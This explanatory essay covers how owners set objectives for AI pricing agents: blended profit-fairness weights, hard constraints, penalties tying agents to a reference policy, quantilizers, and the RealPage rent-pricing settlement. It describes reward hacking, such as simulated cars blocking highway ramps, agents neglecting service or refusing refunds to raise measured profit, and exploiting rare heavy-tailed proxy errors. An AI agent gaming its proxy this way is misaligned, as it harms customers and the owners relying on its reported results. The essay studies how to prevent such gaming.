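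The choice between maximizing revenue and maximizing profit matters more when each unit costs more to supply. For software that costs almost nothing to copy, the two objectives lead to nearly the same price. If each unit cost 60 instead of 20, the profit-maximizing price would be 80, but a shop maximizing revenue would still charge 50 and lose 10 on every sale.

In a blended objective, a weight that suits one measure may be ruinous with the other. When revenue replaces profit in the blend, the formula becomes p = (200w − 100)/(3w − 1). At w = 0.6, the price is then 25 instead of 40, and profit is 375 instead of 1,200.

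A revenue objective has an advantage for service because spending on the help desk does not reduce revenue, so the agent has no reason to cut it. The agent has no reason to spend anything on it either. Like the contractor on a fixed wage, it is indifferent, but unlike the contractor, it may not follow the owner's wishes. Refunds do reduce revenue, so this agent would still refuse them.

### Blends in recent pricing research

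The largest recent trial of a blended pricing objective took place at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that sets daily discounts for new products on Tao Factory, an Alibaba marketplace. The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to progress towards a 14-day sales milestone and 0.2 to return on investment, each compared with successful products in the same category. The team trained a separate program on more than 5 million past pricing decisions to predict the long-run reward of a discount. They then used it to rank the language model's candidate discounts and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

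In a live test covering about 200,000 products, the system increased sales value by 13.2% over 14 days and return on investment by 7.6%, compared with the existing pricing model. A version without the final training on ranked discounts increased them by 7.9% and 5.3%, so training towards the blended reward seems to have helped. But Ma and colleagues report no live test of other weights, so it is unclear whether 0.8 and 0.2 were better than, say, 0.5 and 0.5.

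Both terms measure commercial success, so combining them guards against using ruinous discounts to increase sales but does nothing directly for customers. The system handles equal treatment separately, by keeping individual customers' profiles from the agent so that it cannot set prices according to who they are.

*FairMarket-RL* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) added fairness to the reward in a simulated electricity market with two sellers and one buyer. After each round of trading, a language model read a summary of the prices, profits and unmet demand, then scored fairness to the buyer and fairness between the sellers, each from 0 to 1. Each seller's reward was its profit, minus penalties for unmet demand and unsold stock, plus a weighted bonus for each score. The weights started at zero and rose during training, so the sellers learned to make a profit before the fairness bonuses reached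 full weight.

By the end of training, the scores averaged 0.88 and 0.87, against roughly 0.35 to 0.40 when the researchers set the fairness weights to zero. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sellers were trained to raise scores from the same critic that graded them. The demand figures are more convincing. The sellers met the buyer's full demand in 92% of rounds with the fairness terms, while the share of demand met fell to about 70% without them. The sellers also stayed profitable with the fairness terms, at margins of 24% to 26%.

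Fairness can also affect profit without a separate term in the objective. In *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025), customers compare prices with their contacts, and those who find they pay more become less likely to buy. Avoiding price differences that customers will notice can therefore increase the agent's profit. This brings part of the duty of goodwill into the measured objective, as long as the seller knows how strongly customers react. Customers with no contacts get no such protection, because their demand in the model doesn't depend on anyone else's price.

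*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma, 2026) promises to balance profitability, stability and fairness, but it rewards the simulated sellers only for profit. It measures fairness only afterwards, as how evenly the three sellers share the profits, and this does not measure how they treat customers.

### Several kinds of fairness, and what they cost

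An owner who wants a fairness term has to choose what it should measure. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, study a seller who can charge two groups of customers different prices, and define four kinds of fairness between the groups:

- Price fairness means that both groups face the same price.
- Demand fairness means that the same share of each group buys.
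- Surplus fairness means that the average member of each group gains the same amount.
- No-purchase valuation fairness means that the people who do not buy would have paid the same on average in each group.

They prove that the four kinds of fairness cannot all hold perfectly if the groups differ in how much they value the product on average. A group's average valuation is the sum of three parts: the average valuation of non-buyers times their share of the group, the average surplus, and the price times the share who buy. If all four kinds of fairness held, each part would be the same for both groups, and so would the average valuation. With straight-line demand like the shop's, the only two kinds that can hold together are price fairness and no-purchase valuation fairness.

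The conflict is easy to see if the shop has two groups of 100 potential customers. The amounts people will pay are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in group A and from 0 to 60 in group B. The unit cost is still 20.

| Rule | Price for A | Price for B | Share of A buying | Share of B buying | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 40% | 33% | 2,267 | 1,133 |
| Equal prices | 47.5 | 47.5 | 52.5% | 21% | 2,017 | 1,508 |
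| Equal shares buying | 62.5 | 37.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 2,250 | 1,125 |

Equal prices cost the shop 250, or 11% of its profit. Buyers gain 375 overall, but all of it goes to group A, and more than a third of group B's customers stop buying. Equal access costs the shop only 17, but it widens the price gap from 20 to 25. An owner who asks for "fairness" without saying which kind could get either result.

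Price fairness also costs more as the gap closes. In this example, reducing the gap from 20 to 10 costs 62.5, and closing the remaining 10 costs another 187.5. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for two groups with straight-line demand, the first reductions in the gap always cost the least profit and add the most to total welfare (profit plus consumer surplus). Demand fairness and surplus fairness, by contrast, reduce total welfare at any level in their model.

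Too much price fairness can hurt both the seller and its customers. In one example, the poorer group makes up 35% of customers and will pay at most 1, while the richer group will pay up to 4.5. Once the rule closes more than 22% of the gap between the two groups' prices, the seller does best to charge everyone the richer group's price and lose the poorer group. Profit and consumer surplus are then both lower than with no rule.

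Cohen and colleagues say that a fairness rule always reduces the seller's profit. They assume the seller knows demand exactly, so a rule can only remove options. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) instead have the seller estimate demand from past sales. Fairness then raises profit under certain conditions, because requiring the two groups' estimates to be closer together can correct errors in the data.

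They also compare two ways for a seller to impose fairness. The seller can build it into the estimate of demand and then maximize profit as usual, or estimate demand freely and restrict the prices. The first approach leaves the pricing stage free to pursue profit, which may suit a firm whose sales staff work on commission. When the groups are about the same size and faced similar prices in the past, building fairness into the estimate is better for customers if the aim is a little price fairness, while restricting prices is better for them if the aim is a little demand fairness. In a case study of vaccine pricing, restricting prices to achieve demand fairness gave higher profit and higher consumer surplus than building it into the estimate.

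A rule against discrimination need not make prices low. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) gives an example in which a seller who personalizes prices under such a rule keeps at least 95% of the total gains from trade, compared with less than 40% under a single price for everyone. The rule costs that seller very little and leaves buyers with at most 5% of the gains.

### Three objections to blending

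Critics of blended objectives point out that weights are hard to choose. Equal changes in weight can have very different effects. In the shop, reducing w from 1 to 0.9 lowers the price by 2.4, but going from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers it by 20 and eliminates the profit. Weights also depend on units. Alibaba's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 do not mean that sales matter four times as much as return on investment, because the two terms are on different scales and one is a logarithm.

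The owner can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing among outcomes instead of weights. A table like the one for the shop shows the price, profit and surplus that each weight produces, so the owner can pick the row they prefer. Starting with a small weight on the second term is also fairly safe, since the first increases in that weight reduce profit only slightly. However, the table's accuracy depends on the demand estimate, and the owner has to redo the table when costs or customers change.

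A more technical objection is that a weighted sum can miss some efficient compromises. Suppose a shop must choose one of three plans. The first yields a profit of 10 and a buyer surplus of 0, the second yields 0 and 10, and the third, a moderate plan, yields 4 and 4. Neither extreme plan beats the moderate one on both counts, yet a weighted sum will never select it. If the weights sum to 1, the moderate plan always scores 4, while at least one of the extreme plans scores 5 or more.

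If the shop can alternate between the extreme plans, each side averages 5, which beats the moderate plan. In line with this, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a family of fairness measures, the fairest policies are among those that a weighted sum can reach. It also shows that agents can be fairer if they choose partly at random or keep track of who has done well. Alternating does not help an owner who wants balance every week, since customers who shop in an expensive week gain nothing from a cheap one. In the example shop the problem never arises, because every price between 20 and 60 is best for some weight.

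The best-supported objection is that an agent can satisfy the added term in the wrong way. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) simulates health insurance and consumer credit markets in which a regulator taxes firms' profits. The tax rate depends on how evenly a firm serves different income groups, which gives firms a reason to consider fairness. A flat tax on profit would not change a firm's prices, for the same reason that shrinking a reward does not. The regulator learns the tax schedule by maximizing the firms' average after-tax profit multiplied by a fairness score, which is high when all groups leave the market at similar rates.

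For comparison, they simulated firms that colluded to maximize their joint profit. In the insurance market, collusion raised the fairness score from 0.82 to 0.85, while the share of people who went without insurance rose from 14% to 34%. The colluding firms treated the groups more equally by pricing more people in every group out of the market. Collusion scored highest on the regulator's combined measure, at 0.85 against 0.63 for the learned tax, because that measure includes profit and equality but not how many people can afford the product.

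The learned tax had mixed effects. In the insurance market it raised the fairness score to 0.90 and slightly reduced the number of people without cover. In the credit market it raised the score from 0.66 to 0.77, but the share of people without credit rose from 17% to 22%. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest trying a measure based on consumer surplus. That measure might not be enough by itself, since comparing groups' surpluses can also reward making everyone equally badly off. A safer term would count how many people in each group can afford to buy, as well as the difference between groups.

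Other added terms also have weaknesses. Sellers trained against a language-model critic might learn to produce trading records that read well, and Jadhav and colleagues leave the critic's resistance to manipulation for future work. Shops don't record consumer surplus, so the agent has to estimate it from demand. If the estimate exaggerates how much people value an add-on, the agent can raise its score by selling more of it. An imperfect term can still be better than none, but the owner should check the result with a measure that the agent was not trained on.

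### Weights or hard constraints

The owner can also set a limit that the agent must respect while it maximizes profit, instead of giving the duty a weight. In the shop, if the owner requires consumer surplus of at least 1,152, the agent charges 52, the same price as with w = 0.75. At that price, raising the requirement by one unit reduces profit by a third of a unit, which matches the ratio of the weights, 0.25 to 0.75. A limit has a matching weight whenever the agent knows demand and each extra unit of the duty reduces profit by more than the last.

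The match breaks down when conditions change and the owner leaves the weight and the limit as they were.

| Unit cost | Price with w = 0.75 | Profit | Consumer surplus | Price with surplus of at least 1,152 | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 52 | 1,536 | 1,152 | 52 | 1,536 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 64 | 864 | 648 | 52 | 576 | 1,152 |

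When the unit cost doubles to 40, the weight splits the increase between the shop and its customers, while the constraint makes the shop absorb all of it. At a unit cost of 60, the constraint would force the shop to sell at a loss. At a unit cost of zero, the constraint has no effect, and the agent charges the profit-maximizing price of 50. A constraint therefore suits a duty the owner would not give up for any normal gain in profit, such as paying valid refunds, while a weight suits something always worth having more of but never worth an unlimited sacrifice, such as lower prices.

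Constraints can also use information that is hard to turn into a weight. An owner who cannot measure the value of service can usually see how much the shop spends on it. Putting a weight of w on profit and 1 − w on that spending works badly, because each unit spent takes 1 from profit and adds 1 to spending. The agent spends nothing if w is above 0.5 and as much as it can if w is below 0.5. Requiring the agent to spend at least 100 avoids this problem and recovers most of the value lost when it neglects service, though it may still spend the money badly.

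The shop's constraint has a known cost, but in a busy service the cost depends on how strict the limit is. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a service with limited capacity, such as ride-hailing, where customers wait for admission and some give up if the price is too high. Its system maximizes revenue while keeping the proportion of demand lost to high prices below a threshold. When demand was heavy, ordinary surge pricing raised prices and broke the limit, while the constrained system cut prices.

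Revenue rose as the threshold was loosened from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.6, the three settings tested. At 0.6, the system earned more than surge pricing did. The limit could still have reduced revenue, because the surge prices came from a fixed formula that did not maximize revenue.

Agents can also exploit constraints. The system kept customers from giving up partly by lowering the price and admitting fewer customers, so queues grew during the peak. Customers who are still waiting have not received the service, but they do not count as lost. Chen, Li and colleagues note that a different fairness measure could include waiting time.

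How firmly a limit holds also depends on the method that enforces it. Alibaba's system restricts each day's change in the discount rate to 0.2 and keeps the price between half the list price and the full list price. If the language model proposes a value outside those bounds, the software moves it to the nearest allowed value before it takes effect. Chen, Qian and colleagues state their limit on the difference between two groups' average prices as a constraint, but they train toward it with a penalty on the price difference and a method that hides group membership from the pricing model. Such a penalty is a weighted term in the objective and does not guarantee the limit, so the owner has to check whether the finished agent stays within it.

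## What does tying an agent to a reference pricing policy guarantee?

Weights and constraints protect only the duties that the owner has listed. An owner who cannot list them all may still employ an experienced shop manager who respects most of them. The owner can use the manager's way of running the shop as the reference policy and penalize the agent for departing from it. If the penalty covers everything the agent decides, not just the price, it also protects duties that nobody has thought to list.

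Suppose the manager of the example shop charges 60 and spends 400 on service, which is the ideal amount. The agent's reward is measured profit minus 0.005 times the square of the gap between its service spending and the manager's. Cutting service spending by one more unit raises measured profit by 1 and the penalty by 0.01 times the gap. These effects cancel at a gap of 100, so the agent spends 300. The owner's total falls from 2,000 to about 1,993. Service at the ideal level is worth 400 more than it costs, and the owner loses only about 7 of that 400 without having to estimate what service is worth.

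How well this works depends on the manager. With this penalty, the agent always spends 100 less than the manager, or nothing if the manager spends 100 or less.

| Manager's service spending | Agent's service spending | Owner's total under the manager | Owner's total under the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| 400 | 300 | 2,000 | 1,993 |
| 900 | 800 | 1,900 | 1,931 |

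The penalty gives no protection when the manager spends nothing. The owner loses most when the manager spends 100, because the agent then cuts the first and most valuable units of service. The penalty depends on how far the agent departs from the reference policy, not on how much harm this does, so it also slows improvements, such as cutting the waste of a manager who spends 900.

The agent would also cut more if the penalty were weaker. At half the strength, it would cut 200 from the ideal 400, and the owner would lose about 34. At a quarter of the strength, it would cut all 400.

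### Two measures of distance

A squared gap suits a single number such as service spending. Many policies choose partly at random, though, and the owner then needs a distance between the agent's probabilities, π, and the reference policy's, ρ. The KL divergence averages log(π/ρ), while the chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

χ² = Σ π(p) · π(p)/ρ(p) − 1.

The chi-squared divergence rises much more than the KL divergence when the agent often makes choices that the reference policy rarely makes. Suppose the manager charges 95 on one day in 100 and 60 on the rest, while the agent charges 95 half the time. The KL divergence is about 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence about 24. If the manager charged 95 on only one day in 1,000, the KL divergence would rise to 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence to 249. Both are infinite if the agent ever charges a price that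 the manager never does.

The owner also has to decide what to compare. One option is to compare actions, meaning how often each policy would make a given choice in the same situation. But small differences in actions can add up. Suppose the manager raises the price by 1 or lowers it by 1 each day with equal probability, and the agent raises it on 60% of days. The KL divergence for each day's choice is only about 0.02. After 100 days, the agent's price has risen by 20 on average, while the manager's price would have had less than a 3% chance of rising by at least 20.

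A penalty can catch this drift if it compares how often each policy brings about each situation, such as a price of 80. In a simulation of diabetes care in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the reference policy, yet it leaves patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the true objective. The distinction between penalizing actions and penalizing situations disappears when decisions have no effect on later ones.

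### A guarantee based on correlation

People choose a proxy because it usually goes along with what they want. On ordinary roads, for instance, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true objective is r, where r is above zero, across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Elsewhere, the two can be related in any way. They define reward hacking as what happens when an agent trained on such a proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does.

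In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars learned to raise the average speed by blocking the ramps onto a highway. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation between speed and journey times on ordinary roads gave no information about what would happen if someone did.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true objective cannot fall below the reference level as long as the proxy gain is large enough relative to the chi-squared divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper version:

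true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Here g is the rise in the average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. The true gain is measured in standard deviations of the true objective. χ² is computed over situations and actions together.

The formula comes from splitting the true objective into two parts. Under the reference policy, the true objective equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, such as service quality, that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Raising the proxy by g therefore adds r·g to the true objective, but the new policy may also lower the remainder. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the total change in the policy, and raising the proxy accounts for g² of it. In the worst case, the rest of the change only harms the remainder, which falls by √(χ² − g²).

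With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.5, a chi-squared divergence of 0.29 gives a guaranteed gain of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the divergence is 1.0, the formula gives 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.87 = −0.12, so the owner might still gain but could lose up to 0.12.

Both cases can arise in a simple shop. Suppose the manager chose at random between a price that brings high takings and one that brings low takings, and between good and poor service, so that all four combinations were equally common. The owner's true objective is a weighted sum of takings and service, both measured in standard deviations, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The correlation between takings and the true objective is then 0.8.

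| | Manager | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High takings, good service | 25% | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| High takings, poor service | 25% | 42.5% | 66.5% |
| Low takings, good service | 25% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Low takings, poor service | 25% | 17.5% | 22.2% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Change in takings | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in true objective | 0 | +0.28 | −0.06 |

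Both agents have high takings on 75% of days. The cautious agent gives good service on 40% of days, and the owner gains exactly the guaranteed minimum. The bold agent gives good service on only 11% of days, and the owner would have been better off keeping the manager. An owner who saw only the takings could not tell the two agents apart. The divergence can distinguish them without measuring service quality, as long as it compares what the agents do about service.

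The guarantee disappears once the chi-squared divergence reaches g²/(1 − r²), which is about 0.69 in this example. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, (1/r)·[g − √((1 − r²)χ²)], reaches zero at the same point. At smaller divergences their bound is lower, at 0.22 instead of 0.28 for the cautious agent.

An owner has to know r to use either bound, and few do. The divergence allowed depends heavily on r. For a proxy gain of 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 allows a divergence of up to 1.32, but a correlation of 0.3 allows only 0.27, barely above the minimum of 0.25 that any such gain requires. An owner could estimate r by having people judge a sample of the manager's past decisions and comparing their judgments with the profit on each one.

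Correlation also gives no information about duties that the manager always fulfilled. If the manager paid every valid refund, past records contain no refusals that could show the harm a refusal does. In theory, the penalty then protects these refunds completely, because refusing even one makes the divergence infinite.

### The penalties in simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five simulated tasks in which an agent can exploit a proxy: controlling traffic, setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin, training a chatbot on a learned score, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The insulin task is the most similar to pricing in a shop, because its proxy emphasizes saving money while the true objective is the patient's health.

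The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, so higher numbers are better. For the chatbot, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing situations.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
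| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy on every task, and many times worse on the traffic and insulin tasks. The usual KL penalty on actions prevented this collapse on every task, but it left the agent slightly worse than the reference on the insulin task and brought almost no improvement on the pandemic task.

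The chi-squared penalty beat the reference on all five tasks. In traffic and insulin, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true objective. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, because the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns and an agent that stayed near the reference could not find the much better policies far from it. Tying an agent to a reference can therefore sacrifice a small or very large share of the possible improvement, and designers cannot tell how much from the proxy.

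These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each and reported the one with the highest true reward. As Liu and colleagues point out, an owner who cannot observe the true objective cannot choose the strength that way. But the chi-squared and situation-based penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions did.

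Liu and colleagues propose training the agent against the worst true objective that is consistent with a given correlation. They tested this on the same five tasks, also with five runs each. To choose the correlation without using the true objective, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both the chatbot and the tomatoes. Their method had better worst-case results than the earlier chi-squared penalty and remained competitive on the true objective.

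The new method trains for the worst case, so its better worst-case result is not surprising. A fairer test, on the traffic and pandemic tasks, drew 1,000 possible true objectives at random for each of several correlations. The new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, including ones it had not trained for.

A variant assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A shop owner could list takings, refused refunds and complaints, for example, without deciding how much each one matters. The method also finds the weights under which the agent does worst, which suggests where it is most likely to do harm. But this variant did less well when the true objective included features missing from the list, so it partly brings back the problem of unnamed duties.

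The experiments also exposed a gap between the theory and the software. A program cannot compute exactly how far the agent's situations diverge from the reference policy's, so both teams trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method sometimes entered situations that the reference never did, although the penalty for doing so should have been infinite, because the second network had not been trained long enough to detect them. Training it longer reduced these visits considerably. A shop that relies on such a penalty to protect refunds should still check the refunds.

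### Choosing among the reference policy's own actions

An owner can also limit an agent without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues mention the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer takes the actions the reference policy might choose, ranks them by proxy reward, and keeps the top fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the reference policy chooses it. With q = 0.1, a shop's agent would pick at random from the most profitable tenth of the manager's decisions.

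A quantilizer limits expected harm even if the correlation is unknown. It takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, whatever harm each action causes. If the manager wrongly refuses one refund in 1,000, an agent with q = 0.1 wrongly refuses at most one in 100. It may well reach that limit, because refusing refunds raises profit, so the refusals are likely to fall in the top tenth of actions ranked by profit.

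A quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1, so Liu and colleagues' bound also applies to it. The figures below are for a proxy that follows a bell curve under the reference policy and has a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Fraction kept | Most that harm can multiply | Gain in the proxy | Guaranteed gain in the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
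| 1/2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1.75 | none |
| 1/100 | 100 | 2.67 | none |

Keeping the top third gives the best guarantee of the four. Keeping less raises the proxy further, but the guarantee is gone by the time the agent keeps only a tenth. A shop gets similar protection if it generates several price lists from the reference policy and uses the most profitable one, since with n lists no list becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

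Limiting the agent's expected harm to a multiple of the reference policy's helps only if the reference policy does little harm. If one in 1,000 of its decisions could bankrupt the shop, tripling that probability is too much. The quantilizer also cannot discover anything new, because it takes only actions that the reference policy might take.

### When rare errors are enormous

A KL penalty can fail even when the reference policy is good. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper shows that in this case an agent can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while the true value is no better than under the reference policy.

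The agent does this by seeking out huge errors on rare occasions. Suppose that the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and the agent raises it to 10/t. With t = 1,000, the agent finds such errors 1% of the time, which adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward at a KL divergence of about 0.15. With t = 100,000, it finds them 0.01% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy. It still gains at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.002.

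A chi-squared penalty is much better at preventing this. In the same example, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 10 million as the errors become rarer and larger. In general, the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, cannot exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a small divergence rules out a large gain. The exception is a proxy with an infinite standard deviation.

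Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice. Similar conditions determine whether it works to select only actions whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold, as a quantilizer with a tiny q does.

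To see which case applies to language models, they examined two models that score text for use in training. They had each model score 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of more than 13, so the agent would gain very little by moving that far from the reference policy. Heavy-tailed errors limit what the KL penalty can guarantee, but these scoring models did not display them.

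Pricing could be different, because small errors in estimated demand can lead to very large errors in price. Many pricing programs assume that a 1% rise in price reduces sales by a constant e per cent. The most profitable price is then the unit cost times e/(e − 1). With a unit cost of 20, the best price is 40 if e is 2 and 220 if e is 1.1. If the program estimates e at 1.01, it will recommend 2,020. If it estimates e at 1 or below, estimated profit keeps rising with the price, so there is no best price. Bell-shaped errors in the estimate of e therefore produce heavy-tailed errors in the recommended price.

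Whether this defeats a KL penalty depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy is that of a manager who has always charged between 40 and 80, the penalty rules out a price of 2,020. A reference policy that recalculates prices from uncertain estimates may occasionally set such a price, which the agent could then exploit. Rare bulk orders could also make recorded profits heavy-tailed, even in a shop with sensible prices.

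Kwa and colleagues note that the failure cannot occur if the reward is bounded. In either case, then, the owner can prevent it by limiting the profit that counts from any one decision, or by limiting the price and the size of an order. The limit has to apply to each decision. If the owner limits only the reward for average profit, the agent can still reach that limit through rare, enormous errors and has no reason to do anything useful the rest of the time.

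### Where reference prices come from

Shops can base a reference policy on prices people set in the past, a rule such as adding a margin to costs, or an earlier pricing model. Any of these can introduce faults that the agent would not have developed by itself.

Past prices may reflect costs that have since changed. Suppose the manager charged 60 when the shop's unit cost was 20, and the cost then rises to 40. The best price is now 70, which earns 900, while the old price earns 800. If the penalty is the square of the gap between the agent's price and the old one, the agent charges 65, halfway between the two prices, and earns 875.

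A reference price based on costs adjusts when they change, but it can adjust too much. At a unit cost of 20, the best price of 60 happens to be three times the cost. If the rule is to charge three times the cost, the reference price rises to 120 when the cost reaches 40, and no customer in this shop will pay that much. The same penalty then leads the agent to charge 95 and earn only 275. The out-of-date price does much less damage than this rule, because the best price in this shop rises by only half of any increase in cost.

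People may also have discriminated when they set past prices. Suppose the manager charged customers from one neighbourhood 70 and everyone else 60, although the two groups had the same demand and cost the same to serve. An agent that pursues profit alone would charge both groups 60. An agent with the penalty would charge the first group 65 and everyone else 60, so half of the unfair difference would remain.

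The reverse happens when groups differ in what they will pay. In the earlier example of a shop with two groups, an agent that pursues only profit charges them 60 and 40. A reference price of 50 for both, with the same penalty, brings these prices closer together, to about 55 and 44. An owner should therefore compare the reference prices for similar customers before training, and correct any difference that costs do not explain.

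Using an earlier model as the reference also lets changes accumulate over successive replacements. Suppose the owner replaces the pricing agent every year and ties each new agent to the last one, with the penalty of 0.005 on service spending. The first agent cuts spending from 400 to 300, and its successors cut it to 200, then 100, then zero. Each agent stays within 100 of its reference, but together they remove all the service. The owner's losses grow each time, from about 7 to 27, then 66, and finally 300. An owner can prevent this by tying every new agent to the original manager's policy and changing that reference only after a person has reviewed it.

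### RealPage and the price floor

A reference policy can also preserve coordinated prices. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and aligned their rents.

The alleged design included a reference range, which set limits instead of a penalty. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and ceiling for each type of apartment. It did not recommend rents below the floor, but it could recommend rents above the ceiling. The government called these a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling".

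A price range with a hard floor and a soft ceiling raises average rents even if the underlying model makes no systematic error. Suppose the range for an apartment is $1,500 to $2,000, and the model estimates a rent of $1,350 in a weak month and $2,200 in a strong one, an average of $1,775. Because the software can exceed the ceiling but can't go below the floor, the landlord charges $1,500 and $2,200. That averages $1,850, which is $75 more than the model's estimates.

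In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would require RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned prices between competitors. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) still allows limits on price decreases, but any limit on the daily change in a recommended rent must be equally strict in both directions, and landlords must choose the percentage themselves. Landlords must also be able to let recommendations go as far below the floor as above the ceiling.

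Other terms restrict the data used to set the reference. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. It may use competitors' rents only to train a model that predicts whether tenants will renew, not to calculate a market rent. The company also may not make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation.

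These terms remove the bias in the limits, but landlords can still base recommendations on their own past rents. If coordination had raised a rent from $1,700 to $1,900, an agent that gives equal weight to the $1,900 rent and the independent rent of $1,700 would charge $1,800, keeping half of the increase without any further contact between landlords. In comments on the settlement, the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked the government to explain how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The question is fair because landlords who use the same rule may respond to a market change in the same way, even if each uses only its own data.

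A proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, a landlord in the same case, is stricter about price floors. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar the company from using another firm's software that includes a rent floor or a limit on rent decreases, unless Willow Bridge or the property's owner sets that floor or limit by hand and without other owners' confidential data. The company could still use software that complies with the RealPage settlement.

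A federal judge approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and according to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's own case continued. Renters had sued separately, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a Tennessee court has approved settlements in that case too. The allegations have therefore cost the companies a great deal of money without a trial to decide whether they were true.

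### The cost in revenue

The revenue an owner gives up by keeping an agent near a reference depends mainly on how good the reference is. Suppose the example shop lets its agent charge up to 10% more than the manager did. If the manager charged 56, the agent can reach the best price of 60 and the shop loses nothing. If the manager charged 50, the agent stops at 55 and the shop loses 25 of a possible 1,600. If the manager charged 40, the agent stops at 44 and the shop loses 256.

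A limit on daily changes slows the agent but does not keep it near the manager's prices. If the agent can raise yesterday's price by up to 10%, it moves from 40 to 44, 48.4, 53.2 and 58.6, and reaches 60 on the fifth day. The limit gives the owner time to notice a mistake, and after five days it costs nothing. RealPage limited changes from the previous day's recommendation in this way, and Alibaba's discount system also has a daily limit.

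There is little field evidence on these costs. Alibaba's agent clearly outsold the previous pricing model while staying within fixed price limits, so such limits can leave room for a large improvement. But that trial does not show what the agent would have earned without them.

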